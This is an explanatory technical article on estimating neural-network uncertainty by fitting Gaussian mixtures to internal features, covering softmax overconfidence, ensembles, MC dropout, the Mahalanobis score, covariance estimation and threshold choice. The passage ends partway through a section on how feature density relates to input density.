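# Estimating a neural network's uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian mixture to its internal features

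## Background: features, two kinds of uncertainty, and the standard ways to estimate them

Uncertainty estimation for neural networks estimates how far a user should trust each prediction. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them so that the outputs match known answers on a set of examples. A trained network returns an answer for any input, even one unlike all its training examples, and the answer alone doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar. The best-established methods for estimating uncertainty compare the predictions of several networks, or of several randomised versions of one network, which multiplies the computation needed. Another approach needs less computation because it uses the numbers that a single network computes on the way to its answer. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a probability density made of several bell-shaped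 clusters, to those numbers on the training data, and treats a new input as uncertain when its numbers fall where the density is low.

### Feature vectors and the softmax

A network that classifies photographs is made of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers at a chosen inner layer, usually the one before the output, is the input's feature vector. For example, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses the outputs of the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image). Because the final layer has to separate the classes using only the feature vector, training tends to bring photographs of dogs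 close together in feature space and move them away from photographs of trucks.

The final layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for the possibility that an input belongs to none of them. They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67, and multiplying all three by five raises it to 0.99. An input that produces large feature values can therefore produce high confidence, even if those values resemble none from training.

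Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks become highly confident far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. In that region the logits change linearly with α, each at its own rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes' logits have the same linear part in a region. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common correction for overconfidence, does not change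 the limit.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have an upper bound, but their measurements suggest that the problem still occurs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and recorded the highest class probability for each test image. It averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that fit none of the ten classes. They also scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% for nearly all of these images.

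Softmax confidence can help detect strange inputs even when it is too high on them, because it can still be higher on normal inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Most real digits received even higher confidence, so a threshold on confidence separated the two groups fairly well. Researchers have since used the highest softmax probability as the baseline to improve on with other scores.

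### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so collecting more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric, because even the best model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because they could look the word up in a dictionary.

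An image of a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has aleatoric uncertainty, because people will label it differently no matter how many digits the training set contains. Mukhoti and colleagues use a working definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that is high for an input the network has never seen and falls once the network is retrained with that input in its training set.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a house number shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for such an input. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for an input that the training source could never produce, because no distribution of labels exists for it. A network can learn to predict the noise in its outputs, such as noise from a poor sensor, but Kendall and Gal (2017) found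 in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that this alone does not identify OOD inputs.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a system can decline to answer or ask for more labels. It may not matter for a system that must answer at once. In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which new examples people label. Labeling the scrawled digit wastes effort, but the model can learn from the label of a clear, unfamiliar image.

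The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can depend on which measurements are available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when a single measurement describes each example but separate completely when a second is added, which removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. They also divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about whether the chosen type of model can represent the truth and doubt about whether training found the best model of that type. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually mean something close to the second, uncertainty about the network's parameters after training. The standard methods measure this narrower quantity. Five networks of the same design share its limitations, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is right.

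### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

The standard methods find several settings of the weights that all fit the training data and compare their predictions on the new input. The predictions have to agree close to the training data but can differ elsewhere, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network does this by replacing each weight's single value with a probability distribution. It starts from a prior p(w), often a Gaussian centred on zero, and uses Bayes' rule to obtain the posterior p(w | D), which gives most probability to weights that explain the training data D. The prediction averages over the posterior:

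p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, commonly an independent Gaussian for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters because each weight needs a mean and a width. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the posterior as the chain runs longer, but it needs much more computation.

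Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that they rely less on one another, and it is normally turned off after training. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network T times, and takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) derived this procedure as a form of variational inference in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. In one demonstration, they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1 and made 100 passes at each angle. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 to 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the softmax output for the winning class varied over nearly its whole range, although a single pass could have returned a high value.

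A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty without a Bayesian derivation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train M networks separately on the same data and average their predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Training each network on its own random resample of the data gave worse results in their experiments, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. When the target is a number instead of a class, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

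Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also question the Bayesian reading of dropout. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, yet practitioners often fix the dropout rate without using that data. They find it more plausible to see MC dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey, describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard and MC dropout as a widely used lightweight option that tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. It attributes this difference to the shape of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss has many separate valleys, and networks with different starting weights settle in different ones, whereas dropout and the usual variational approximations explore the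 surroundings of a single valley. The survey cautions that the ensembles' advantage shrinks when the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that some research recovers much of the benefit with fewer computing resources. It rates feature-density methods highly for OOD detection but notes that they also miss the differences between valleys.

The table gives the costs, with S for the number of random passes and M for the number of networks.

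| Method | Training | Forward passes per test input |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax only | 1 run | 1 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 1 run at about twice the cost | S |
| Bayesian network, MCMC | very expensive sampling | S |
| MC dropout | 1 run | S |
| Deep ensemble | M runs, usually 5 | M |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 1 run, then 1 pass over the training set | 1 |

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the computation.

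### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

For classification, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is through entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of exactly one bit. For a Bayesian network or an ensemble,

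H[y | x, D] = I[y; w | x, D] + E_w[ H[y | x, w] ]

The left side is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The last term is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label, and it represents epistemic uncertainty.

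An example with two models and two classes shows how this works. The entries under each model are its probabilities for the classes, and the entropies are in bits.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

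The averaged prediction is an even split for every input, so predictive entropy cannot distinguish them. On A, each model predicts an even split, as it should for an ambiguous digit. On B, each model gives one class a fairly high probability, but the models favor different classes, as expected for an unfamiliar input.

Suppose we have only Model 1. Its entropy is 1.00 on A and 0.47 on B, so the unfamiliar input, B, appears less uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble has similar predictive entropy on two inputs but clearly higher mutual information on one, then at least some of its members have lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other. A single network's softmax entropy may be high or low on an OOD input, and retraining the network from new starting weights can change which it is.

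Input C shows a weakness of the split. The two models predict different classes, but the mutual information is close to zero because both predictions have low confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss this criticism and the alternatives researchers have proposed, which compare pairs of the models' predictions. They also regard the decomposition as a modelling convention, since the same variability can be aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another.

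### Measures of a good uncertainty score

Researchers can't observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they test an uncertainty score by how well it works for a task such as OOD detection. They mix test inputs from the training source with inputs from elsewhere and check whether the OOD inputs score higher. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen input from the training source. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

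In error ranking, the score should be higher where the prediction is worse. For a classifier, AUROC can measure this too, with wrong predictions in place of OOD inputs. When errors vary in size, as when a network predicts an energy or a force, the natural measure is the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the errors. A value of 1 means the scores and errors have the same order throughout, and 0 means they have no monotonic relation.

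AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so a high score can overstate how well a method finds them. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.97 for finding errors. But only 1.7% of the predictions were wrong, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the error rate, was 0.48. Averaged over thresholds, about half of the flagged digits had been classified correctly.

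AUROC and Spearman correlation depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration in the strict sense depends on their values, so that among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A score can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that always assigns 10% to each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. A negative log density may rank errors well, but it is not a probability of error, so its calibration can't be measured until someone converts it into one.

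Hendrycks and Gimpel treat OOD detection and error prediction as separate problems, and one of their experiments shows that the same score can work much better for one than for the other. They trained a network to label the part of speech of each word in newspaper text and used its softmax confidence for both tasks. The AUROC was 0.96 for finding the network's mistakes on newspaper text, 0.80 for telling newspaper words from words in tweets, and 0.61 for telling them from words in weblogs, whose style is closer to the newspaper's.

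A CIFAR-10 classifier gets every house number wrong, so a score that flags these unfamiliar images also flags all the errors on them. Detecting OOD inputs and predicting errors can require different scores when the input is a slightly blurred photograph of a dog. An OOD detector should flag the photograph because it comes from an altered source, but an error predictor should let it pass if the network still recognises the dog. In that case, no single ordering of the inputs can be perfect on both tests.

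## How the score is computed

To compute the feature density score, an engineer trains the network as usual, then runs the training set through it again and stores each example's feature vector. The engineer then fits a Gaussian mixture to the stored vectors and scores each new input by how low the mixture's density is at its feature vector. The network's weights do not change after training, so its predictions stay the same. None of the steps requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

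Let z be a feature vector containing D numbers. A mixture of K clusters has the density

p(z) = Σₖ aₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ)

where aₖ is the weight of cluster k and the weights sum to one. Each cluster is a Gaussian with its own mean μₖ and covariance matrix Cₖ:

N(z; μ, C) = (2π)^(−D/2) |C|^(−1/2) exp( −½ (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The covariance matrix has D rows and D columns. Its diagonal contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together. The determinant |C| grows with the volume the cluster fills. The score is

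u(z) = −log p(z)

and a higher value means more uncertainty.

The score has no natural zero, so it is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same mixture. A density can exceed 1, which makes the score negative, and multiplying every feature by ten raises every score by D log 10 without changing anything else about the data. Software has to work with logarithms throughout because, with 2,048 features, the constant (2π)^(−D/2) alone is about 10⁻⁸¹⁷, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

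### Fitting with labels

For a classifier, the simplest choice is one Gaussian per class. If class k has nₖ of the n training examples, then

aₖ = nₖ / n

μₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ zᵢ

Cₖ = 1/(nₖ − 1) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

with the sums running over the examples of class k. Statisticians call this Gaussian discriminant analysis. It involves no search, because a program can keep running totals of the vectors and their products and finish after one pass through the training set. Mukhoti and colleagues use this fit in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), on a network trained with spectral normalisation, a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. Their score adds up the density from all the classes, so the class that the network predicts for the new input doesn't enter into it.

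The labels can come from the network's own predictions instead of from people. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses a detector that draws a box around each object it finds in an image. The paper computes the class means from the detector's own detections on the training images, grouped by predicted class.

One Gaussian per class may not be the best description of the features. Suppose the class "dog" contains close-ups and distant shots that form two separate groups in feature space. A single Gaussian has its highest density at its mean, which lies between the groups, where there may be no training examples. Mukhoti and colleagues also point out that the labelled fit maximises the joint likelihood of features and labels, while the best density estimate maximises the likelihood of the features alone and the best classifier maximises the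 likelihood of the labels given the features. On synthetic data with three classes and 4% wrong labels, each of these objectives had a different optimal mixture. DDU therefore uses the mixture only for epistemic uncertainty and keeps the softmax for class probabilities and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Fitting without labels

A network that predicts a number has no classes to count. Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, fit a mixture to the features of a network that predicts the forces on atoms. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning examples to clusters and updating the clusters. The assignment is partial. In each round, EM first computes the share of example i that belongs to cluster k,

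rᵢₖ = aₖ N(zᵢ; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼ N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

and then recomputes every weight, mean and covariance as in the labelled fit, except that each example now counts towards each cluster in proportion to its share. A round never lowers the likelihood of the training features, but the process can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so the starting point matters. Zhu and colleagues take the initial means from k-means, a simpler method that assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.

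The number of clusters also has to come from somewhere. The likelihood alone can't settle it, because extra clusters nearly always fit the training features better. Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges for every adjustable number:

BIC = q log n − 2 log L

Here L is the maximised likelihood, n is the number of feature vectors and q is the number of parameters. The mixture with the lowest BIC is chosen. A full covariance matrix gives each cluster many parameters. With 16 features, as in the larger of the two networks, one more cluster adds 1 weight, 16 means and 136 distinct covariance entries, or 153 parameters in total. The training set of 100 structures with 27 atoms each gives 2,700 feature vectors, so an extra cluster lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 600.

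With 128 features, the number of parameters per cluster rises to 8,385. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) work at that size in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* and weigh BIC against the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each vector is to its own cluster than to the next one. EM maximises the likelihood of the features directly, so it avoids the mismatch in the labelled fit, but it requires these extra choices.

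### A worked example

This example has two features and two clusters with equal weights. Cluster A is centered at (0, 0) with variance 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, so it is long and flat. Cluster B is centered at (6, 0) with variance 1 in both. The features are uncorrelated within each cluster.

The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the centre of A, and A's standard deviation in that direction is 2, so the point is 1.5 standard deviations away. The point (0, 2) is 2 units from the centre, but the standard deviation in that direction is 0.5, so it is 4 standard deviations away.

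| Point | Ordinary distance to A | Distance to A in standard deviations | Distance to B in standard deviations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.62 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 6.32 | 10.53 |

Both determinants equal 1, so each cluster's density is exp(−½ d²) / 2π, where d is the distance in standard deviations. At (3, 0), cluster A contributes 0.0517 and cluster B 0.0018. Half their sum is 0.0267, and the negative log is 3.62. At (0, 2), cluster A contributes 0.000053 and cluster B almost nothing, so the negative log of half their sum is 10.53. The second point is nearer to A in ordinary distance, but its density is about a thousand times lower.

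The determinant matters when clusters differ in size. Suppose both of B's variances shrink to 0.01, so that its determinant falls to 0.0001. The point (−4, 0) is 2 standard deviations from A, and (6.3, 0) is 3 standard deviations from B, so (6.3, 0) is more unusual by distance to the nearest cluster. But (6.3, 0) is less unusual by density, with a score of 2.42 against 4.53 for (−4, 0), because B has half of the probability in a tiny area and its density is still high at 3 standard deviations. Density reflects how crowded the area around a point is, while distance reflects how unusual the point would be as a member of its nearest cluster.

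### The Mahalanobis score

The quantity d in the example is the Mahalanobis distance, and its square already appears in the exponent of the Gaussian:

d²ₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum, d² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ. Here yᵢ is how far z lies from the mean along the cluster's i-th principal direction, and λᵢ is the cluster's variance in that direction. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that d is the ordinary distance after a "whitening" step that removes correlations and rescales every direction to variance 1.

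A widely used score follows from the mixture density after two simplifications. First, give all the clusters the same covariance C, which researchers call a tied covariance, and the same weight 1/K. The determinant is then the same for every cluster, and

u(z) = constant − log Σₖ exp( −½ d²ₖ(z) )

Second, keep only the largest term of the sum, which belongs to the nearest cluster. The sum lies between that term and K times that term, so this step changes the score by at most log K, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Dropping the constant and the factor ½ leaves

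u_M(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced this score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), reversing its sign so that a high value means confidence. They estimate C by subtracting each example's class mean from its feature vector and pooling the remainders from all classes. Müller and Hein point out in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that this gives the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. Newer detectors such as *MahaVar* (2026) still start from this estimate. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class.

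With a tied covariance, density and distance can rank two points differently only when the points' scores are nearly equal. The difference in the worked example requires clusters of different sizes, which a tied covariance cannot represent.

### The link to the softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues support the tied Gaussian assumption with a result from classical statistics. Suppose that each class really is Gaussian in feature space, with a shared covariance C and class frequencies aₖ. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class k as

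P(k | z) = aₖ exp(−½ d²ₖ(z)) / Σⱼ aⱼ exp(−½ d²ⱼ(z))

Expanding the exponent gives

−½ d²ₖ(z) = −½ zᵀC⁻¹z + μₖᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The rest is a softmax over the logits

fₖ = wₖᵀz + bₖ, with wₖ = C⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log aₖ

A network's final layer has this form. If each class had its own covariance, the first term would differ between classes, and the logits would be quadratic in z.

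An accurate softmax layer doesn't imply that the classes are Gaussian, because it specifies the probability of each class given the features z but not how common those features are. Multiplying the joint density of features and labels by any positive function of z, then rescaling it to total one, leaves the class probabilities given z unchanged. For example, if a single feature z has two equally common Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the probability of the second class given z is 1 / (1 + exp(−2z)). If z is instead uniform between −3 and 3 and the labels follow the same formula, the same softmax layer is still exactly right, but neither class is Gaussian. The density of the second class rises from almost zero at −3 to its maximum at 3, then drops to zero. A Gaussian fitted to that class peaks at about 1.4 and extends well past 3, where there are no data.

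Even if the classes are Gaussian, the softmax weights do not determine their shape. For any shared covariance C, the means μₖ = C wₖ reproduce the weights, and the class frequencies can be chosen to match the biases. The term −½ zᵀC⁻¹z cancels in the class probabilities, but it makes the density fall as z moves away from all the classes. The usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so it doesn't push the features towards any particular density.

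Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might also follow" a Gaussian distribution. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and SVHN. This result supports the positions of the clusters but only weakly tests their shape, because classification only requires finding the right cluster, while the uncertainty score depends on how the density falls off around it.

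Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that softmax features should not have a tied covariance. The final layer takes the inner product of the feature vector with each class's weights, which depends heavily on direction, so they expect each class to stretch outwards from the origin along its own ray. When they trained a digit classifier with only two final features and plotted them, the classes did form such rays. A shared covariance cannot fit clusters that stretch in different directions. The score still detects unfamiliar images well in networks with hundreds of features, which Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute to directions in feature space that the classifier hardly uses.

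### Estimating the covariance with many features

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 4.2 million entries, or 17 MB at four bytes each. The table compares three choices for a classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. The third column gives the minimum number of examples needed for the covariance estimate to be invertible, though a good estimate needs many more.

| Covariance | Storage | Minimum training examples | Multiplications per test input |
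|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, full | 17 GB | 2,049 in every class | 4.2 billion |
| Tied, full | 17 MB | 3,048 in total | 6 million |
| Separate, variances only | 8 MB | 2 in every class | 2 million |

The number of examples is often the tighter limit. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) explain in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* that a covariance matrix computed from n examples has rank at most n − 1. If that is less than D, the matrix is singular, which means that the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions, and the distance formula divides by it. ImageNet, the standard large set of labelled photographs, has at most 1,300 training images per class, so every separate covariance for 2,048 features is singular. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, slightly too few for the 512 features of the network that Lee and colleagues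 used. The tied estimate avoids the problem in both cases because it pools the examples from all classes. Müller and Hein write that attempts to apply full mixtures to ImageNet-scale networks after ordinary training had not succeeded.

The network itself can also produce zero variances. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) fitted a single Gaussian to features of photographs of defect-free industrial products to find defective ones. When the features were taken just after a ReLU, some were zero in every defect-free image, so dividing by their standard deviation often failed.

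**Shrinkage** repairs a singular or unstable estimate by mixing it with a simple matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

C_shrunk = (1 − ρ) C + ρ (tr C / D) I

Here tr C is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If C has variances 4 and 0 along its two principal directions, ρ = 0.1 changes them to 3.8 and 0.2. A deviation of one unit in the second direction then adds 5 to the squared distance instead of making it infinite. A covariance estimated from few examples exaggerates the difference between large and small variances, and the adjustment counteracts this bias by lowering the large ones and raising the small ones. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for the ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. The 2026 object detector combines their formula with a tied covariance.

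Talur and colleagues show how much the covariance estimate can affect the score's performance. They trained a language model to recognise the intent behind a user's request from only five examples per intent, and used the Mahalanobis score to find requests outside the known intents. The AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance of the 768 features from the 60 training examples. It rose to 0.99 when they kept the same network but used the full dataset of about 30,000 requests to estimate the covariance, which shows that the network's features already separated the two groups. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

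In practice those extra examples do not exist. Shrinkage with ρ fixed at 0.1 raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, recovering a good part of the loss, and the Ledoit–Wolf formula did equally well. Setting every entry of the covariance matrix except the variances to zero also gave 0.94. On a dataset with 150 intents and ten examples of each, the 1,500 examples outnumbered the features, and shrinkage made no difference.

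**Dimension reduction** keeps only some of the principal directions. *ReMaD* drops those with the smallest variance, on the grounds that dividing by a small variance magnifies noise. But two earlier experiments found that these directions carry most of the signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked the 512 principal directions of a CIFAR-10 network's features by variance. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with only the top 9 directions and 20.5% with only the other 503. However, the 503 were better for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the top 9 and 0.94 for all 512.

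Rippel and colleagues got a similar result on industrial photographs. Discarding the directions that held the last 1% of the variance lowered the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934, whereas keeping only those directions gave 0.961. This may be because normal images hardly vary in these directions, so even a small deviation is a sign of something new. The variance in these directions is also the hardest to estimate from few examples. Shrinkage is therefore the safer default, since it limits their influence without removing them. Discarding them makes more sense when there is evidence that they contain mostly noise.

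### Choosing a threshold

A system that has to accept or reject an input needs a cutoff. Practitioners usually score familiar examples that the network did not train on and set the cutoff at, say, the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of familiar inputs raise a false alarm. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest using a quantile of the training set's own densities instead. This avoids setting data aside, but the network has adapted to its training examples, so their features may sit closer to the class means than those of new examples from the same source. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed the intended one.

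Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, turn the held-out method into a statistical test. In its simplest form, with m held-out examples, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out examples, the chance that p is at most α is no more than α. This guarantee holds for any score and requires no Gaussian assumption. With 99 held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score can satisfy it and still miss nearly every unfamiliar input.

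Haroush and colleagues compute a p-value for each class and reject an input only if the largest is at most α. Testing against only the predicted class weakens the guarantee, because the prediction may be wrong. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and α = 5%, this raises their bound on the false alarm rate to almost 10%.

The cutoff can be derived from theory instead of held-out data. If z comes from a Gaussian cluster, whitening turns it into D independent standard normal numbers. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares, so it follows the chi-square distribution with D degrees of freedom, which has mean D and variance 2D. The cutoff for a desired false-alarm rate can be calculated from this distribution. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this rule to the situations that a game-playing or control network observes.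 In two dimensions, the cutoff for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.99. In the first worked example, the point (3, 0) would pass with a squared distance of 2.25, and (0, 2) would fail with 16.

The rule becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimated variances as the number of features grows. With 2,048 features, the squared distance averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and the 5% cutoff is about 2,154, only 5% above the average. If the true variances are 5% larger than the estimated ones, about half of all familiar inputs exceed the cutoff.

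Rippel and colleagues tested the rule on their industrial photographs. After they enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, a target of 4.6% false alarms produced 19.3% with their smaller network and 56.0% with a larger one. Without the copies, a target of 0.3% produced false alarms on 99.8% of normal images. Yet the larger network was the better detector by AUROC, at 0.97 against 0.93, so its scores ranked the images well and only the theoretical cutoff was wrong.

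Small samples explain part of this failure, but the rule would fail even with plenty of data because real features are not Gaussian. Müller and Hein examined networks trained on more than a million images. If the fitted Gaussians were right, the feature vectors of a class would all have nearly the same length. In one network, SwinV2, the lengths varied far more than in samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians, and extreme values were much too common. The classes also had different variances. In a typical direction, a class's variance differed from the shared variance by about half in SwinV2 and by about a fifth in the network whose features were closest to Gaussian, both well above the 5% margin.

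Setting the cutoff on held-out data keeps the overall false-alarm rate right despite this, but unequal spread still determines which classes get the false alarms. When Müller and Hein set the cutoff to accept 95% of familiar images, the rejected ones came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting raised that number to 728.

### Computing cost

Running the network takes most of the computation. ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 2,048 features, needs about 4 billion multiplications per image. Adding one feature vector to the running total for a tied covariance takes about 4 million more, or 0.1% of that number. The covariance must then be inverted once. For each new input, the tied score whitens the feature vector and compares it with 1,000 whitened means, which takes about 6 million multiplications. Separate full covariances would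 need 4.2 billion, doubling the computation per prediction and removing part of the advantage over an ensemble.

The mixture adds very little computation when the network has few features and the mixture has few clusters. Zhu and colleagues report that almost all the computation goes into the features, which are computed once for the mixture and ten times for their ensemble of ten networks. Some versions require more computation. The full method of Lee and colleagues, for example, calculates a gradient to shift each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance. It also combines scores from several layers, using weights fitted on validation data.

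Retraining the network changes its features, so the old mixture no longer applies and must be refitted to newly collected features. Adding a class takes less work if the network stays fixed. Lee and colleagues do this by computing the new class's mean and covariance and averaging that covariance into the shared one.

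## When feature density reflects the density of the training data

A low feature density score means that many training examples have feature vectors similar to the new input's. Those examples may still look nothing like the new input, because a network can give very different inputs the same features. How closely the score follows the density of the training data therefore depends on how the network maps inputs to features.

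### Density under an invertible map

The simplest case is a smooth, invertible map f that produces as many features as there are input numbers. The change-of-variables formula then relates the two densities:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

Here p_X is the density of the training inputs and p_Z is the density of their features. J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f brings them together. A mixture that fitted the features perfectly would give the score

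u(f(x)) = −log p_X(x) + log |det J(x)|

An invertible linear map stretches volumes equally everywhere, so the last term is constant and the score ranks inputs by their density. A nonlinear map can change the ranking. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f(x) = x². The density of the features is then 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9, so the score would rate 0.9 as more unusual than 0.1 even though both inputs are equally common.

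### Networks that discard information

The formula does not apply to an ordinary classifier, which produces fewer features than it has input numbers, so its Jacobian is not square and has no determinant. For example, Wide ResNet-28-10, an image classifier common in this research, turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features. The feature density at a point combines the probability of all inputs that map to it.

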